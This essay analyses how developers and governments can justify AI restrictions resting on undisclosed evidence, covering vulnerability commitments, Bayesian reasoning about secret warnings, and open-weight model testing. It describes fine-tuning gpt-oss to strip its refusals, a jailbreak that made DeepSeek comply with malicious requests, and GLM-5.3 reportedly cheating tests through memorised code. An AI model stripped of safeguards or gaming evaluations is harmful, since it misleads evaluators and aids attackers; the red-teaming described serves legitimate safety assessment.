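Anthropic has used commitments on a large scale, starting in April with the unpatched flaws that Claude Mythos Preview found. Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, admitted that withholding details made some of their claims "difficult to verify" and published hashes of several hidden findings. One finding was a flaw in an unnamed virtual-machine monitor, the software that keeps customers' programs apart on a shared cloud computer.

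Anthropic promised in its launch announcement to reveal the specifics once a fix was in place. Carlini and colleagues set a firmer deadline of 90 plus 45 days after reporting a flaw to the people responsible for the software. The deadline matters because fixes are slow. As of 2 November, Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws and knew of patches for 629, about one in eight, according to its public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026).

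The dashboard lists 7,349 commitments. Before Anthropic reports a flaw, its entry contains only the hash and a date. Afterwards, the entry also shows how serious the flaw is. When the disclosure period ends, Anthropic adds the name of the software and the type of flaw. Withdrawn commitments stay on the list, marked as withdrawn, which makes it harder to quietly drop an embarrassing one.

Anthropic takes the "date committed" from its own records and warns that it can be earlier than the date on which it computed the hash, so the listed date doesn't prove that the hash existed by then. Proving that requires a copy of the list that somebody else saved on or before that date.

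By November the dashboard listed a memory flaw in Firecracker, a virtual-machine monitor written in Rust, that resembles the one Carlini and colleagues left unnamed. To check whether the two flaws are the same, a reader needs the original document to compute its hash and compare it with the one from April.

The security blog flyingpenguin complained in April that the system card for Mythos gave no count of flaws and no false-positive rate. The dashboard now supplies both, and its strongest evidence comes from people outside Anthropic. The six hired firms reviewed 6,376 candidate flaws and confirmed 6,009, or 94.2%. That is only about a sixth of the 37,966 candidates, though, and Anthropic prioritises the most serious ones, so the rate may not hold for the rest. Anthropic also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reported flaws to the software's maintainers without this independent check.

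In April, hired reviewers had matched Claude's severity rating exactly in 89% of 198 cases. In November the figure was 88% of 1,868, which suggests that the small early sample was a fair guide. Agreement was lower for the flaws Claude rated critical. Reviewers agreed on only 170 of these 302 (56%) and moved most of the others down to high. Readers can work this out because Anthropic published the full comparison.

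None of this shows that Mythos was uniquely dangerous, which was the reason for restricting it. The firms judged whether each flaw was real and how serious it was, but not whether an older model would have found it. The dashboard also pools findings from Mythos Preview with those of other Claude models. It is good evidence that Anthropic's models find many real flaws, but it provides very little evidence about marginal uplift.

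### Proofs that reveal nothing else

A zero-knowledge proof goes further than a commitment by letting someone prove a statement about hidden data without revealing the data. In principle, a developer could commit to a model's weights and a secret set of questions, then prove that the model scored 60% on those questions. Outsiders would not see the weights or the questions, and would not have to trust the developer's calculation of the score.

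Researchers have proposed such proofs for auditing AI models, but no developer or government seems to have used one to support a claim that a frontier model is too dangerous to release. *Expanding External Access* lists them among the tools that could let evaluators study a model without exposing its secrets, but says they must first become more efficient on large computations. It says the same of secure enclaves, protected hardware in which an evaluator can test a model without either side fully revealing what it holds. Enclaves also still require all parties to be online at once.

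Proofs that took less computation would also suit some evidence better than other evidence. A computer can check whether an attack takes control of a program, so a developer might one day prove that it holds a working exploit without publishing it. For a laboratory trial, a proof could confirm that 15 is half of 30, but somebody would still have to check in person that 30 beginners had taken part.

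## Does undisclosed evidence count for nothing?

Reviewers, commitments and proofs can only persuade people who are willing to give undisclosed evidence some weight. Critics of AI restrictions tend to give it very little, with good reason, though even severe critics can stop short of calling it worthless. A secret warning is worth something if the person giving it is more likely to do so when the danger is real than when it isn't, but secrecy makes it hard to find out how much more likely.

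### The critics' case

In *Propaganda or Science*, the anonymous blogger 1a3orn (2023) checked every source on biological weapons cited in a policy paper on open weights from the Centre for the Governance of AI. Some AI researchers shared the post on social media, according to Semafor's *AI-assisted bioterrorism is top concern for OpenAI and Anthropic*.

1a3orn asks restrictors for evidence on two points. They should show that a model gives people information they cannot easily get from the internet, textbooks or videos, which is the question of marginal uplift. They should also show that a lack of information is what stops people from making biological weapons. Few people could build an atomic bomb from a physics textbook, because they would still need refined uranium, so governments can control the uranium and leave the textbooks alone. If information made up only 0.1% of the difficulty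 of making a biological weapon, a model could remove at most 0.1% of it. (This assumes the difficulties are separate, but good advice might also help someone through the laboratory steps.)

Nobody outside Anthropic could apply these tests to the company's own evidence. In 2023 Anthropic hired Gryphon Scientific to spend more than 150 hours trying to get harmful biological information out of Claude, and declined to tell Semafor more about the findings. Anthropic's public post said that models without safeguards could help a malicious person work faster than with the internet alone, and that the effect was probably small but growing fast. 1a3orn asked what "small" meant, whether the experts had also spent 150 hours with a search engine, and whether a few textbooks would have helped as much as the model.

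Even so, 1a3orn called Anthropic's statements "more than zero evidence", but objected that, like a remark by someone who seemed pretty smart, they were not a sound basis for policy. On this view, secret evidence can change what a reader believes without meeting the burden of proof.

1a3orn also argues that an experiment supports a conclusion only if its results could have contradicted that conclusion. Two of the published studies, including the one by Gopal and colleagues, had no group that used only a search engine, so they could not show whether a search engine would have supplied the same dangerous information as a chatbot. After the criticism, Gopal and colleagues revised their paper to say that the extra training on virology papers had not taught the model anything, but according to 1a3orn they reported no experiment to support this. In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, one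 of the researchers accepted that some of the criticism was justified.

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, turned the demand for a baseline into a six-step checklist. Anyone who claims that open models add to a risk should:

- name the threat and who would carry it out
- describe how much of the risk exists already
- describe the existing defences
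- give evidence of the marginal risk
- say how easily defenders could adapt
- state the assumptions and uncertainties

Kapoor and colleagues applied the checklist to seven published studies of misuse, on subjects from phishing to biological weapons, and found six incomplete. Gopal and colleagues' study lacked four of the six steps, including evidence of marginal risk. Kapoor and colleagues add that an incomplete study isn't necessarily flawed, but it isn't enough on its own to show that open models increase the risk.

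Public evidence can meet this standard. Kapoor and colleagues found that open models added considerable risk in one area, fake sexual images of real people, because people had used them to make vast numbers of such images. But that evidence came from harm that had already happened, and nobody wants to wait for the same kind of evidence about a pandemic. Secrecy is only a partial excuse for not completing their checklist, since an official can usually describe the existing risk, the existing defences, how easy it would be to adapt and the assumptions without revealing secret evidence.

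Critics also point to the interests of those who favor restrictions. 1a3orn traced much of the funding behind the biological studies to the foundation Open Philanthropy, and suggested that it may have sincerely wanted an answer and mistakenly funded experiments that could not give one, or that it may have wanted citations to support a ban. 1a3orn approvingly cites a paper arguing that knowledge is not the main obstacle to making biological weapons, and commenters replied that the foundation had also supported the institute that housed the paper's author.

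Officials have interests too. *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (Marcus, 2026) describes 132 pages of records, most of them blank, that the government gave Protect Democracy in September. The group's lead counsel, Deana El-Mallawany, told Marcus that regulating in secret is "fertile ground for corruption and autocratic abuse" and for avoidable mistakes. Both want the government to publish its criteria and justifications, but neither says that secret evidence is worthless.

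Critics say that earlier alarms were exaggerated. Lentzos, Littlewood and colleagues (2024) observed that many headlines gave the impression that AI was putting sophisticated biological weapons within reach of anyone who wanted them. ZME Science's *Chatbots won't help anyone make weapons of mass destruction* describes similar fears from late 2022 and argues that chatbots may help a bioterrorist get started, but not much more.

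This argument is weaker than it looks, because the absence of an attack does not show that a warning was false, and a newspaper's record of exaggeration is little evidence that a testing agency exaggerates. Reassurances also go out of date. In February 2024 Kapoor and colleagues judged that open models added little risk in the automated search for software flaws, but noted that the risk would change as models improved. Two years later Anthropic reported that Mythos, a closed model, had found thousands of serious flaws. This does not refute a verdict on open models, but it shows how quickly the model abilities on which such a verdict depends can change.

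A SecureBio employee gave the best reply to 1a3orn in the comments under *Propaganda or Science*. The employee wrote that people who work on biological risk have been convinced partly by things they can share and partly by things they can't, such as realistic ways for a non-expert to make the 1918 flu virus. But the employee conceded that someone who has misunderstood a secret example is still wrong. Secrecy also makes the mistake harder for others to catch.

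1a3orn answered that a group that wants laws passed because of secret information has to be "absolutely above reproach". In 1a3orn's view, the group should explain its public reasoning very clearly, say what would prove it wrong, and invite trusted opponents to work with it for pay. 1a3orn was asking for much better evidence, without ignoring evidence that has to stay secret.

### How much should a secret warning change a reader's mind?

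Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives an answer once a reader has estimated how reliable the warning is. Suppose that one in ten new models of a certain kind is dangerous, and that a government agency tests them all in secret. It announces secret evidence of danger for 80% of the dangerous models and also, through caution, error or self-interest, for 20% of the harmless ones. (These are made-up numbers. Nobody knows the real ones.)

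Out of 1,000 models, 100 are dangerous and the agency warns about 80 of them. The other 900 are harmless and it warns about 180 of those. It therefore gives 260 warnings, and 80 of them, or 31%, are right. In symbols, where *D* means that the model is dangerous and *W* that the agency gives a warning:

P(*D* | *W*) = (0.8 × 0.1) / (0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9) = 0.08 / 0.26 ≈ 31%

The warning has tripled the probability of danger, so ignoring it would be a mistake. But it is not proof, because the model is still more likely to be harmless than dangerous.

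If the agency raises false alarms about 60% of harmless models, it gives 540 false warnings along with the 80 true ones, and the probability of danger is only 13%. If it raises false alarms about 80% of them, a warning doesn't change the probability at all. Anyone who says that secret evidence counts for nothing is therefore saying that the agency would be just as likely to give the warning if the model were harmless. That may be true of officials who decide on a restriction first and look for reasons afterwards, but it is a strong claim about every agency and every company.

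It also has an awkward consequence. With the original numbers, the agency stays silent about 20 dangerous models and 720 harmless ones, so its silence lowers the probability of danger to under 3%. Someone who gives its warnings no weight can't be reassured by its silence either. (Silence is only reassuring if the agency is free to speak. CAISI's silence since June 2026 says nothing about any model, because officials told it to stop publishing.)

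Readers normally estimate a false-alarm rate from earlier warnings that somebody later checked. If an agency never releases its evidence, nobody learns how often it was wrong. This is the best version of the complaint that secret claims can't be tested. If a reader thinks false-alarm rates of 20% and 60% are equally likely, the average is 40%, which gives a probability of danger of about 18%. If an agency releases old evidence once the danger has passed and turns out to have been right, its next warning will be more persuasive.

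The reader's initial probability matters too. A reader who began at 1% would reach only about 4% after the original warning, while one who began at 50% would reach 80%. Two people can therefore reason well from the same secret warning and still disagree sharply. Public evidence, such as tests of older models, can bring their initial probabilities closer together.

Suppose an independent reviewer sees all the evidence and endorses 90% of true warnings and 10% of false ones. She endorses 72 of the 80 true warnings and 18 of the 180 false ones, so 80% of her 90 endorsements are right. She rejects the other eight true warnings and 162 false ones, so a rejection leaves the probability of danger at about 5%, lower than before the agency issued its warning.

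If the agency shows her only a summary that it has chosen, a false warning may look almost as convincing as a true one. If she still endorses 90% of the true warnings but now also endorses 70% of the false ones, her endorsement raises the probability from 31% to 36%.

| What the reader hears | Dangerous models that fit, out of 100 | Harmless models that fit, out of 900 | Probability of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
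| Nothing yet | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| A warning, with 20% false alarms | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| A warning, with 60% false alarms | 80 | 540 | 13% |
| The first warning, endorsed by a reviewer who saw everything | 72 | 18 | 80% |
| The first warning, endorsed by a reviewer who saw a chosen summary | 72 | 126 | 36% |
| The first warning, rejected by a reviewer who saw everything | 8 | 162 | 5% |

The 80% figure depends on the reviewer not sharing the agency's mistakes. If both wrongly believe that a harmless bacterium is a fair substitute for a pathogen, she will endorse the false warnings that rest on that belief, so her endorsement adds little.

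Repeated warnings can mislead in the same way. Suppose five reports each mention the agency's finding. A reader who treated them as five independent warnings would multiply the odds of danger by four for each one, from 1 to 9 up to 1,024 to 9, and would be 99% sure of the danger. If all five reports rely on the same secret file, the probability is still 31%. 1a3orn found something like this in the public literature, where a surprising number of citations led back to one experiment without a control group.

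### From belief to decision

A government does not have to be sure that a model is dangerous before restricting it. In a simple model of the decision, it should restrict when

*p* × *H* > *C*

where *p* is the probability that the danger is real, *H* is the harm that the restriction would prevent if it is, and *C* is the cost of the restriction, including the good that people would have done with the model.

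Suppose a restriction would cost $2 billion and would prevent $10 billion of harm if the danger is real. The government should then restrict if *p*, the probability that the danger is real, is above 20%. A warning based on secret evidence is enough if it leaves readers at 31%, but not if a higher false-alarm rate at the agency, with nothing else changed, leaves them at 13%.

If the harm would be $100 billion, the government should act once the probability reaches 2%. The 10% probability before the warning was already enough, so the secret evidence makes no difference to the decision. An official in this position can argue in public about the size of the harm instead of asking for trust. Judge Warren reasoned this way about the hydrogen bomb article, and the argument is just as open to abuse here.

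Many disputes that seem to be about secret evidence are about *H* or *C*. 1a3orn notes that the 2001 anthrax attacks killed five people, and argues that even a hundred such attacks could be worth accepting if open models sped up cures for several cancers. A commenter under *Propaganda or Science* replied that the right comparison was a pandemic, and that a model good enough to help cure cancer would probably help bioterrorists too. Their estimates of the harm differ by a factor of thousands or more, and a secret test of a model would not settle that difference.

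Estimates of the harm are very uncertain. A forum post, *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released*, estimates that openly releasing models that significantly help amateurs make biological weapons would cause around 100,000 expected deaths a year. This assumes that such models would raise the yearly chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which killed around 30 million people, by somewhat more than 0.1 percentage points. An increase of exactly 0.1 points would give 30,000 expected deaths a year, so reaching 100,000 would take an increase of about a third of a point, or deadlier pandemics. The estimate also depends heavily on the number of reasonably competent bioterrorists, which is uncertain, according to the post. Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?* similarly argues that the risk depends on whom the tools would help most.

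The comparison with other models belongs in *H*, because a restriction prevents almost no harm if attackers can get the same help elsewhere. The missing baseline is therefore a serious objection. If Anthropic was right that other models could do what worried officials about Fable 5, even *p* = 1 would not have justified the June order.

How much people lose from a restriction depends on how long it lasts. In the comments under *Propaganda or Science*, 1a3orn says limits on open models would be much less worrying if they were really temporary, but doubts that regulators would ever loosen them. The Fable 5 order shows that a restriction on one product can end quickly, but it is weak evidence about general rules. Kapoor and colleagues say their checklist covers only part of the decision, because it leaves out the benefits of releasing a model and what people lose if a developer doesn't release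 it.

### When is silence damning?

Readers can also learn from what those restricting a model leave out. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and, in *Good News and Bad News*, Paul Milgrom worked out when buyers can infer bad news from a seller's silence. *What the Seller Won't Tell You* (Milgrom 2008) uses the example of a furnace salesman who shows a customer a chart of one furnace's lifetime cost. A sensible customer wonders what other charts he has.

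Suppose the invented laboratory has measured a marginal uplift of 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 or 50 percentage points, and readers think all six equally likely. The laboratory wants readers to believe that the figure is high. It can't lie, and it can publish the figure for free. If it says nothing, readers at first expect the average, 25 points, so a laboratory that found 30, 40 or 50 does better by publishing. Silence then implies a figure of 0, 10 or 20, and readers expect 10. A laboratory that found 20 now publishes too, which lowers the expected figure to 5, so a laboratory that found 10 also publishes. Since every laboratory with a figure above 0 publishes, readers can take silence to mean 0. Economists call this process unravelling.

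Now suppose that a result of 40 or 50 points is too dangerous to publish, even as a bare figure, so laboratories with those results stay silent whatever readers think. A laboratory that found 30 still publishes, but one that found 0, 10 or 20 now does better by staying silent. Readers who hear nothing know only that the figure is 0, 10, 20, 40 or 50, so they expect the average, 24, and can't tell the weakest results from the most alarming ones.

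Readers should therefore judge each omission from a study separately. If a laboratory won't publish its transcripts, readers should not conclude that the transcripts are harmless. If it won't say how many volunteers it had or whether it had a comparison group, though disclosing this would have almost no downside, readers can reasonably assume that it had few volunteers and no comparison group. The same reasoning applies to a company that wants to release a model. Readers have some reason to suspect that the nine developers in the transparency index that published no risk results with their models either had bad results or never ran the tests.

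Real sellers often disclose less than this theory predicts. Dranove and Jin (2010), in *Quality Disclosure and Certification*, reviewed evidence from healthcare, education and finance and concluded that unravelling often does not happen, which creates a need for outside bodies to report on quality. Those bodies may have conflicts of interest, like stock analysts who work for the brokerage selling the shares.

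*Strategic Information Disclosure* (Hotz and Xiao, 2006) shows that when customers care about different features, a firm may have good reason not to disclose its quality, even if disclosure is free and the quality is high. An official who restricts a model also has several audiences, and might withhold a harmless comparison because it would embarrass an ally or because it belongs to a company, as the report on Fable 5 belonged to Amazon.

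Readers may also not know whether the restrictor has the information. The Commerce Department may have kept quiet about other models in June because the comparison undermined its order, or because it had never made one. For the public these are almost equally bad, since in either case the department had not shown marginal uplift. Uncertainty about what someone knows does not always protect them. *Covert Learning and Disclosure* (Escudé, 2026) models a sender who investigates in secret and can misreport only to a limited extent. The receiver ends up as sceptical as possible, and this leads the sender to reveal everything it found. The result depends on the sender being unable to make things up freely.

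Reporting habits also weaken the inference from missing evidence to bad results. Reuel and colleagues found that 96.5% of the benchmark results they gathered lacked at least one of the basic settings needed to repeat the test. Where a developer and an outside tester had reported on the same thing, the outsiders gave 16.6% of these settings and the developers gave none. The settings are rarely hazardous, so disclosure theory would treat their omission as damning. But when almost everyone leaves something out, its absence from one report reflects the field's habits more than that developer's results. If developers adopted a reporting standard such as STREAM, each omission would be more informative.

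### The bias in the public record

Counting only published studies, as some critics would, understates the risk when researchers withhold the hazardous ones. Suppose that researchers run 20 studies of whether AI models help beginners with dangerous biology. Five find that they do, and the researchers withhold three of those as too dangerous to publish. The published record then has two positive results in 17 studies, or 12%, when the true share is five in 20, or 25%. The withheld studies are also likely to be the ones that found the largest effects, so the published ones would understate the size of the effect too.

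Results that find no effect are much safer to publish than results that find one. Kapoor and colleagues cite two 2024 studies in which language models did not significantly improve access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet. Those studies are public, while Anthropic's 2023 findings and the nuclear agency's tests of Claude are not. A critic who counts only published studies will therefore tend to underestimate the danger, though this doesn't prove that the undisclosed results are alarming.

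The published record can also be biased in the other direction. Researchers may not bother to publish a study that found nothing, or may avoid disappointing a funder who expected danger. If nine of the 15 negative studies also went unpublished, the record would show two positive results in eight, or 25%. That is the correct rate, but a reader could not know that the two biases had cancelled out.

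*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* proposes that researchers report all their results, including negative ones. In its early check, one of ten alignment papers met the standard for complete reporting. With so few papers, the true share could be anywhere from about 2% to 40%.

A register would help even if the hazardous studies stayed secret. If researchers listed all 20 studies before starting them, then published 17, two of which found that AI helped beginners, and marked the other three as withheld, readers would know that between two and five studies had found such help, or 10% to 25%. They could reasonably lean towards the higher figure, because a study that found no help is rarely too dangerous to publish. The register would also keep advocates of restriction from exaggerating the number of withheld studies.

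## Do open weights change what must be shown?

A developer that discovers a danger in a closed model can still act on it. Anthropic switched Fable 5 off in June and brought it back less than three weeks later. Nobody can switch off a model whose weights are public, so evidence that arrives after an open release can only justify restricting later models. Publishing the weights also lets anyone, including adversaries, repeat the tests and remove the safeguards. These differences affect how much evidence someone needs to justify a restriction, when they need it, and how much of it is worth keeping secret.

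### Evidence that comes too late

Suppose a new model has a 10% chance of being dangerous, and three more months of testing would settle the question. Waiting would cost $200 million in lost use. If the model is dangerous and stays available, it will do $10 billion of net harm, spread evenly over five years. (These numbers are made up.)

With closed weights, the developer can release the model now, keep testing it and withdraw it after three months if the tests go badly. A dangerous model would do $500 million of harm in that time, so waiting is worth the cost only if the probability of danger is above 40%. With open weights, the developer can't withdraw the model, so the harm would be the full $10 billion and waiting is worth the cost if the probability is above 2%. If the probability is 10%, the same evidence supports releasing the closed model and delaying the open one.

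Suppose a rival will publish the weights of an equally dangerous model in six months, whatever this developer does. Holding back then prevents only six months of harm, or $1 billion, and the threshold rises to 20%. On these numbers the developer should publish now, though the rival may be making the same calculation about this developer.

People who want caution and people who want openness stress different halves of this example. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of a catastrophe so far is not evidence of safety, and that waiting for clear evidence of harm could be a serious mistake. *Policy Approaches*, a survey of options by the US Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), notes that if other countries with capable developers don't restrict open weights, the risks will persist regardless of US policy. It also warns that restrictions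 could slow safety research and push talent and investment abroad.

In 2024 NTIA concluded that the evidence on marginal risks and benefits was insufficient to show either that restrictions were warranted or that they would never be appropriate. It recommended that the government collect evidence about open models, compare it with "thresholds of concern" and then possibly act. This was a reasonable reading of thin evidence, but monitoring released models can only show that the next one will probably cross a threshold. To stop the first model that does, officials would also need to test models before developers publish the weights.

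The evidence was thin partly because few people had tested models given the extra training that an attacker with the weights could do. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security told the agency that none of the small studies so far had measured how much a model deliberately trained on, for example, virology papers would increase someone's ability to make a biological weapon.

### Testing the model an attacker would build

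Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models in August 2025, its researchers tried to turn the larger model into the most dangerous version they could. Developers of earlier open models had usually reported how often the model refused unsafe requests. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), the OpenAI researchers' paper on the test, points out that refusal rates describe only the released version.

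They imagined an attacker with technical skill, specialist data and perhaps a seven-figure dollar budget for computing, but without the means to build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests in further training, which cut refusals to nearly zero without damaging its general abilities. They then trained it in biology, using a web browser and specialist questions, and separately in hacking, using 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which a player breaks into a system to find a hidden piece of text.

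On one set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. The modified model beat the approximate expert score of 20%, so reporting only the released model's score would have been badly misleading. The modified model was still worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols. It scored one point higher than o3, a closed OpenAI model, on one of the company's biology tests and lower on the others. In outside tests by SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's open R1 model.

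The hacking training achieved little. The model had never refused those tasks, and it mostly failed for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up too early. Neither the modified model nor o3 got through any of the simulated networks without hints.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) considers whether attackers could train the model up to "High" capability, which for biology means giving novices meaningful extra help to create known threats. An internal Safety Advisory Group concluded that even OpenAI's own training methods had not brought the model to that level. OpenAI also asked whether the release would significantly advance the biological abilities of open models, and found that on most tests another open model already scored at or near the same level.

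The argument depends heavily on OpenAI's own judgement that o3 was below High. A reader who doubts that judgement learns much less from the comparison. Wallace and colleagues also concede that they may have understated the worst case, since their training sets were small and their tools simple. They did not restore the documents about dangerous weapons that OpenAI had filtered out of the original training data. They also took the shortcut of giving the rival open models no additional training, which errs on the side of caution because it makes gpt-oss look more dangerous by comparison.

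OpenAI described its methods only in outline and kept the modified weights private. This secrecy is less of a problem for readers than it would be with a closed model, because anyone with enough money and skill can download gpt-oss and try to build a more dangerous version. Outsiders can therefore refute OpenAI's reassurance without its cooperation.

Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying on marginal risk alone, the standard that Kapoor and colleagues defend. If each open release raised the best open score on a dangerous skill by three points, and officials ignored any increase below five, ten releases would raise the score by 30 points without any of them failing the test. Because nobody can withdraw an open model, each release permanently raises the baseline for judging the next one. Wallace and colleagues suggest considering absolute risk as well.

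### Tests that anyone can repeat

CAISI began publishing assessments of Chinese open models in September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of overtly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for American models. This comparison is useful to a company building a customer service agent, but it matters much less for an attacker with a private copy, who could also train the refusals out of an open model that refuses more often, as OpenAI did with its own open model.

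CAISI (2026) reported in May that DeepSeek V4 Pro was about eight months behind the leading American models, while DeepSeek's own figures suggested about two months. Much of the difference between these estimates comes from three of CAISI's nine tests, two of which are not public. V4 Pro trailed Anthropic's Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on those three, and was ahead or within five points on the other six.

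CAISI chose its tests before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones that made DeepSeek look worst. Outsiders can download V4 Pro and repeat the public tests, but they have to trust CAISI's results on the private ones.

UK AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July, estimated that leading open models trailed closed ones by four to seven months on hacking. The institute gave each model five attempts at 70 short tasks. It also tested them on "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

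| Open model | Tester | What the test measured | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI | Nine tests in five subjects | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 5 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | The long simulated attack | More than 7 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | The long simulated attack | Just under 7 months |

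The institute trusts the short tasks more because it has far more of them than simulated networks. It says it probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. An attacker might well make that effort.

The institute also says that the gap was six to ten months through most of 2025 and has since narrowed. That comparison relies on internal tests that the institute had not published. UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from December 2025, used outside data on models' abilities and put the gap at four to eight months, which would mean it has hardly narrowed. The two sets of figures may measure different things. Readers can check only the institute's July figure, not its earlier one.

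Open weights let several organisations test the same model and disagree in public, as they did over GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai launched in August. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that the AI security company Irregular tested the released weights and found that the model refused nothing and completed three of 13 multistage attacks at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model. According to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*, OpenAI's closed GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a similar but not identical assessment.

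Anthropic reported a much smaller gap. In its tests, GLM-5.3 produced working attacks in 12% of attempts and Mythos in 14%. Anthropic sells closed models and could benefit from limits on open ones, but the finding also weakens the company's case for restricting Mythos.

Irregular also found a reason to distrust some alarming scores. In a separate test of whether GLM-5.3 could spot flaws planted in open-source code, the model drew on memorised code in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined. A model that has memorised the original code can spot the change without being good at finding flaws in unfamiliar software.

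A government that secretly concluded that GLM-5.3 was dangerous could not hide this for long from a capable enemy, who could run the same tests. Keeping the test scores secret would mainly disadvantage the public, though it would also keep the finding from attackers without the money or skill to test the model themselves. It would make sense to hide anything that saves an attacker work, such as the best prompts, the training data or a modified copy of the weights.

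UK AISI evidently accepted some risk of drawing attackers' attention to GLM-5.2 by naming it the best open model for hacking and estimating that one run of the simulated attack cost $46, against roughly $85 for Anthropic's Opus models. But the model's abilities were already public, and defenders needed the warning.

### Reassuring results are easier to publish

OpenAI could publish its gpt-oss tests partly because the results were reassuring. If the modified model had reached High, the company would probably have kept the weights closed, with little reason to explain why. If it had found the danger only after the release, publishing the result would have told attackers which model to download and how to train it. The public record of worst-case tests will therefore overrepresent reassuring results, as the record of uplift studies does.

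The US government's publications follow a similar pattern. When CAISI published its DeepSeek assessment in 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates". The June 2026 instruction to stop publishing assessments had exceptions. On 23 July CAISI (2026) published a joint assessment with UK AISI of the Chinese company Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, and by late October NIST had described GLM-5.3 as the most capable open model for hacking, about four months behind American systems. Both findings placed a Chinese model behind American ones.

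Officials may simply have thought these findings urgent. The Kimi assessment wasn't entirely reassuring either, since it reported that the model's safeguards did not stop it from attempting attacks. But Khanna (2026), a Democratic congressman, complained to Lutnick that CAISI had reportedly stopped publishing its findings on propaganda in Chinese models, which the administration's own AI plan had told it to assess. Because officials choose to release assessments one at a time, the published ones may not reflect a general American lead.

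With open models, outsiders can correct this bias. Irregular did not need Z.ai's permission to publish an unflattering result. Nobody outside OpenAI could have published such a result about a closed model that OpenAI had shelved.

### How long does a secret stay useful?

A developer that hides transcripts of a closed model carrying out an attack withholds something attackers cannot produce themselves. Once an open model can carry out the same attack, attackers can generate their own transcripts, and hiding the old ones achieves little. The lag between closed and open models, which UK AISI calls a "preparation time" for defenders, is therefore also roughly how long such transcripts are worth hiding.

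Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. With a lag of four to seven months, an open equivalent would appear between early August and early November. In July the joint assessment found Kimi K3 well behind. On a public test of turning known browser flaws into attacks, Kimi scored 32%, while the best American models averaged 76%. Kimi never gained full control of the target in 41 tasks, while the leading models did so in 20. GLM-5.3 appeared in August and was almost level with Mythos, according to Anthropic's September figures.

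On that one test, open models caught up in about five months. Irregular's results suggest that the newest closed models were still far ahead on long attacks, so the lag depends on the skill. UK AISI also warned that the lag it measured may not predict how soon open models will match Mythos, which was an unusually large jump.

The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* suggests one reason dangerous skills might spread more slowly than general ones. If Chinese developers train their models on the answers of American ones, a practice called distillation, their models will learn little about hacking, because American companies block those answers. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, has accused Moonshot AI of distilling Fable. The theory fits Kimi's results, since the model was much stronger on general tests, but GLM-5.3's later score is harder to explain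 this way.

The lag also matters for the software flaws that Mythos found. Anthropic's disclosure deadline of about four and a half months is close to the short end of the estimated lag, and in November most of the flaws it had reported still had no known patch. If open models can find some of those flaws on their own, withholding the details protects users less each month.

A short lag between closed and open models leaves officials little time to review secret evidence before acting. Suppose a cleared panel takes two months to examine a closed model, and a legal challenge takes another three. If open models catch up after ten months, a restriction is still useful for five months. If they catch up after six, it is useful for one, and if they catch up after four, the restriction has lost its use before the challenge ends. Officials would do better to agree on the tests and the reviewers in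 advance.

A brief restriction can still be worthwhile. If a restriction prevents $100 million of expected harm a month and costs $50 million a month in lost use, it is as justified for four months as for ten. Defenders can also use the time to fix software. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 465*, interprets the British figures as a sign that the gap between the "controllable frontier" and the open frontier is shrinking. Clark co-founded Anthropic, which keeps its models closed, but his interpretation is fair if the institute's internal figures are right.

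Because open models lag behind closed ones, a restrictor could name a public test and promise to publish its evidence once an open model matches the closed one on it. This would work better for hacking than for biology. UK AISI says its results don't carry over to other abilities, and even if an open model could describe a little-known route to a pathogen, people might not think to ask about it, so naming the route might still be dangerous. Evidence that exposes an informant would also remain sensitive after an open model catches up.

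### What governments have proposed since 2024

The US government first tried to control the export of model weights in January 2025. According to *The Open Weight Paradox*, a post on the forum LessWrong, the rule covered models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations but exempted any model whose weights were already public. The Trump administration abandoned the rule that May. The administration's voluntary testing framework of 2026 reportedly excludes open models too.

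The June order against Anthropic may have helped the case for open models. Lawfare reports that Z.ai released GLM-5.2 the next day and advertised it as a model any business could download and run without worrying about borders. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still work, but only at the right chokepoints.

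By July, officials were considering several ways to discourage American companies from using Chinese models, including limits on government purchasing and cybersecurity warnings, according to an Axios report relayed by ChinaTechNews' *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026). The Commerce Department had also looked at putting Chinese laboratories on its Entity List, which would in effect require Americans to get a licence to use their technology. In November the administration was weighing a milder idea, requiring companies to disclose on their websites when they use Chinese AI, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump administration weighs forcing US firms to disclose Chinese AI use*. The administration had not yet restricted or punished any Chinese developer.

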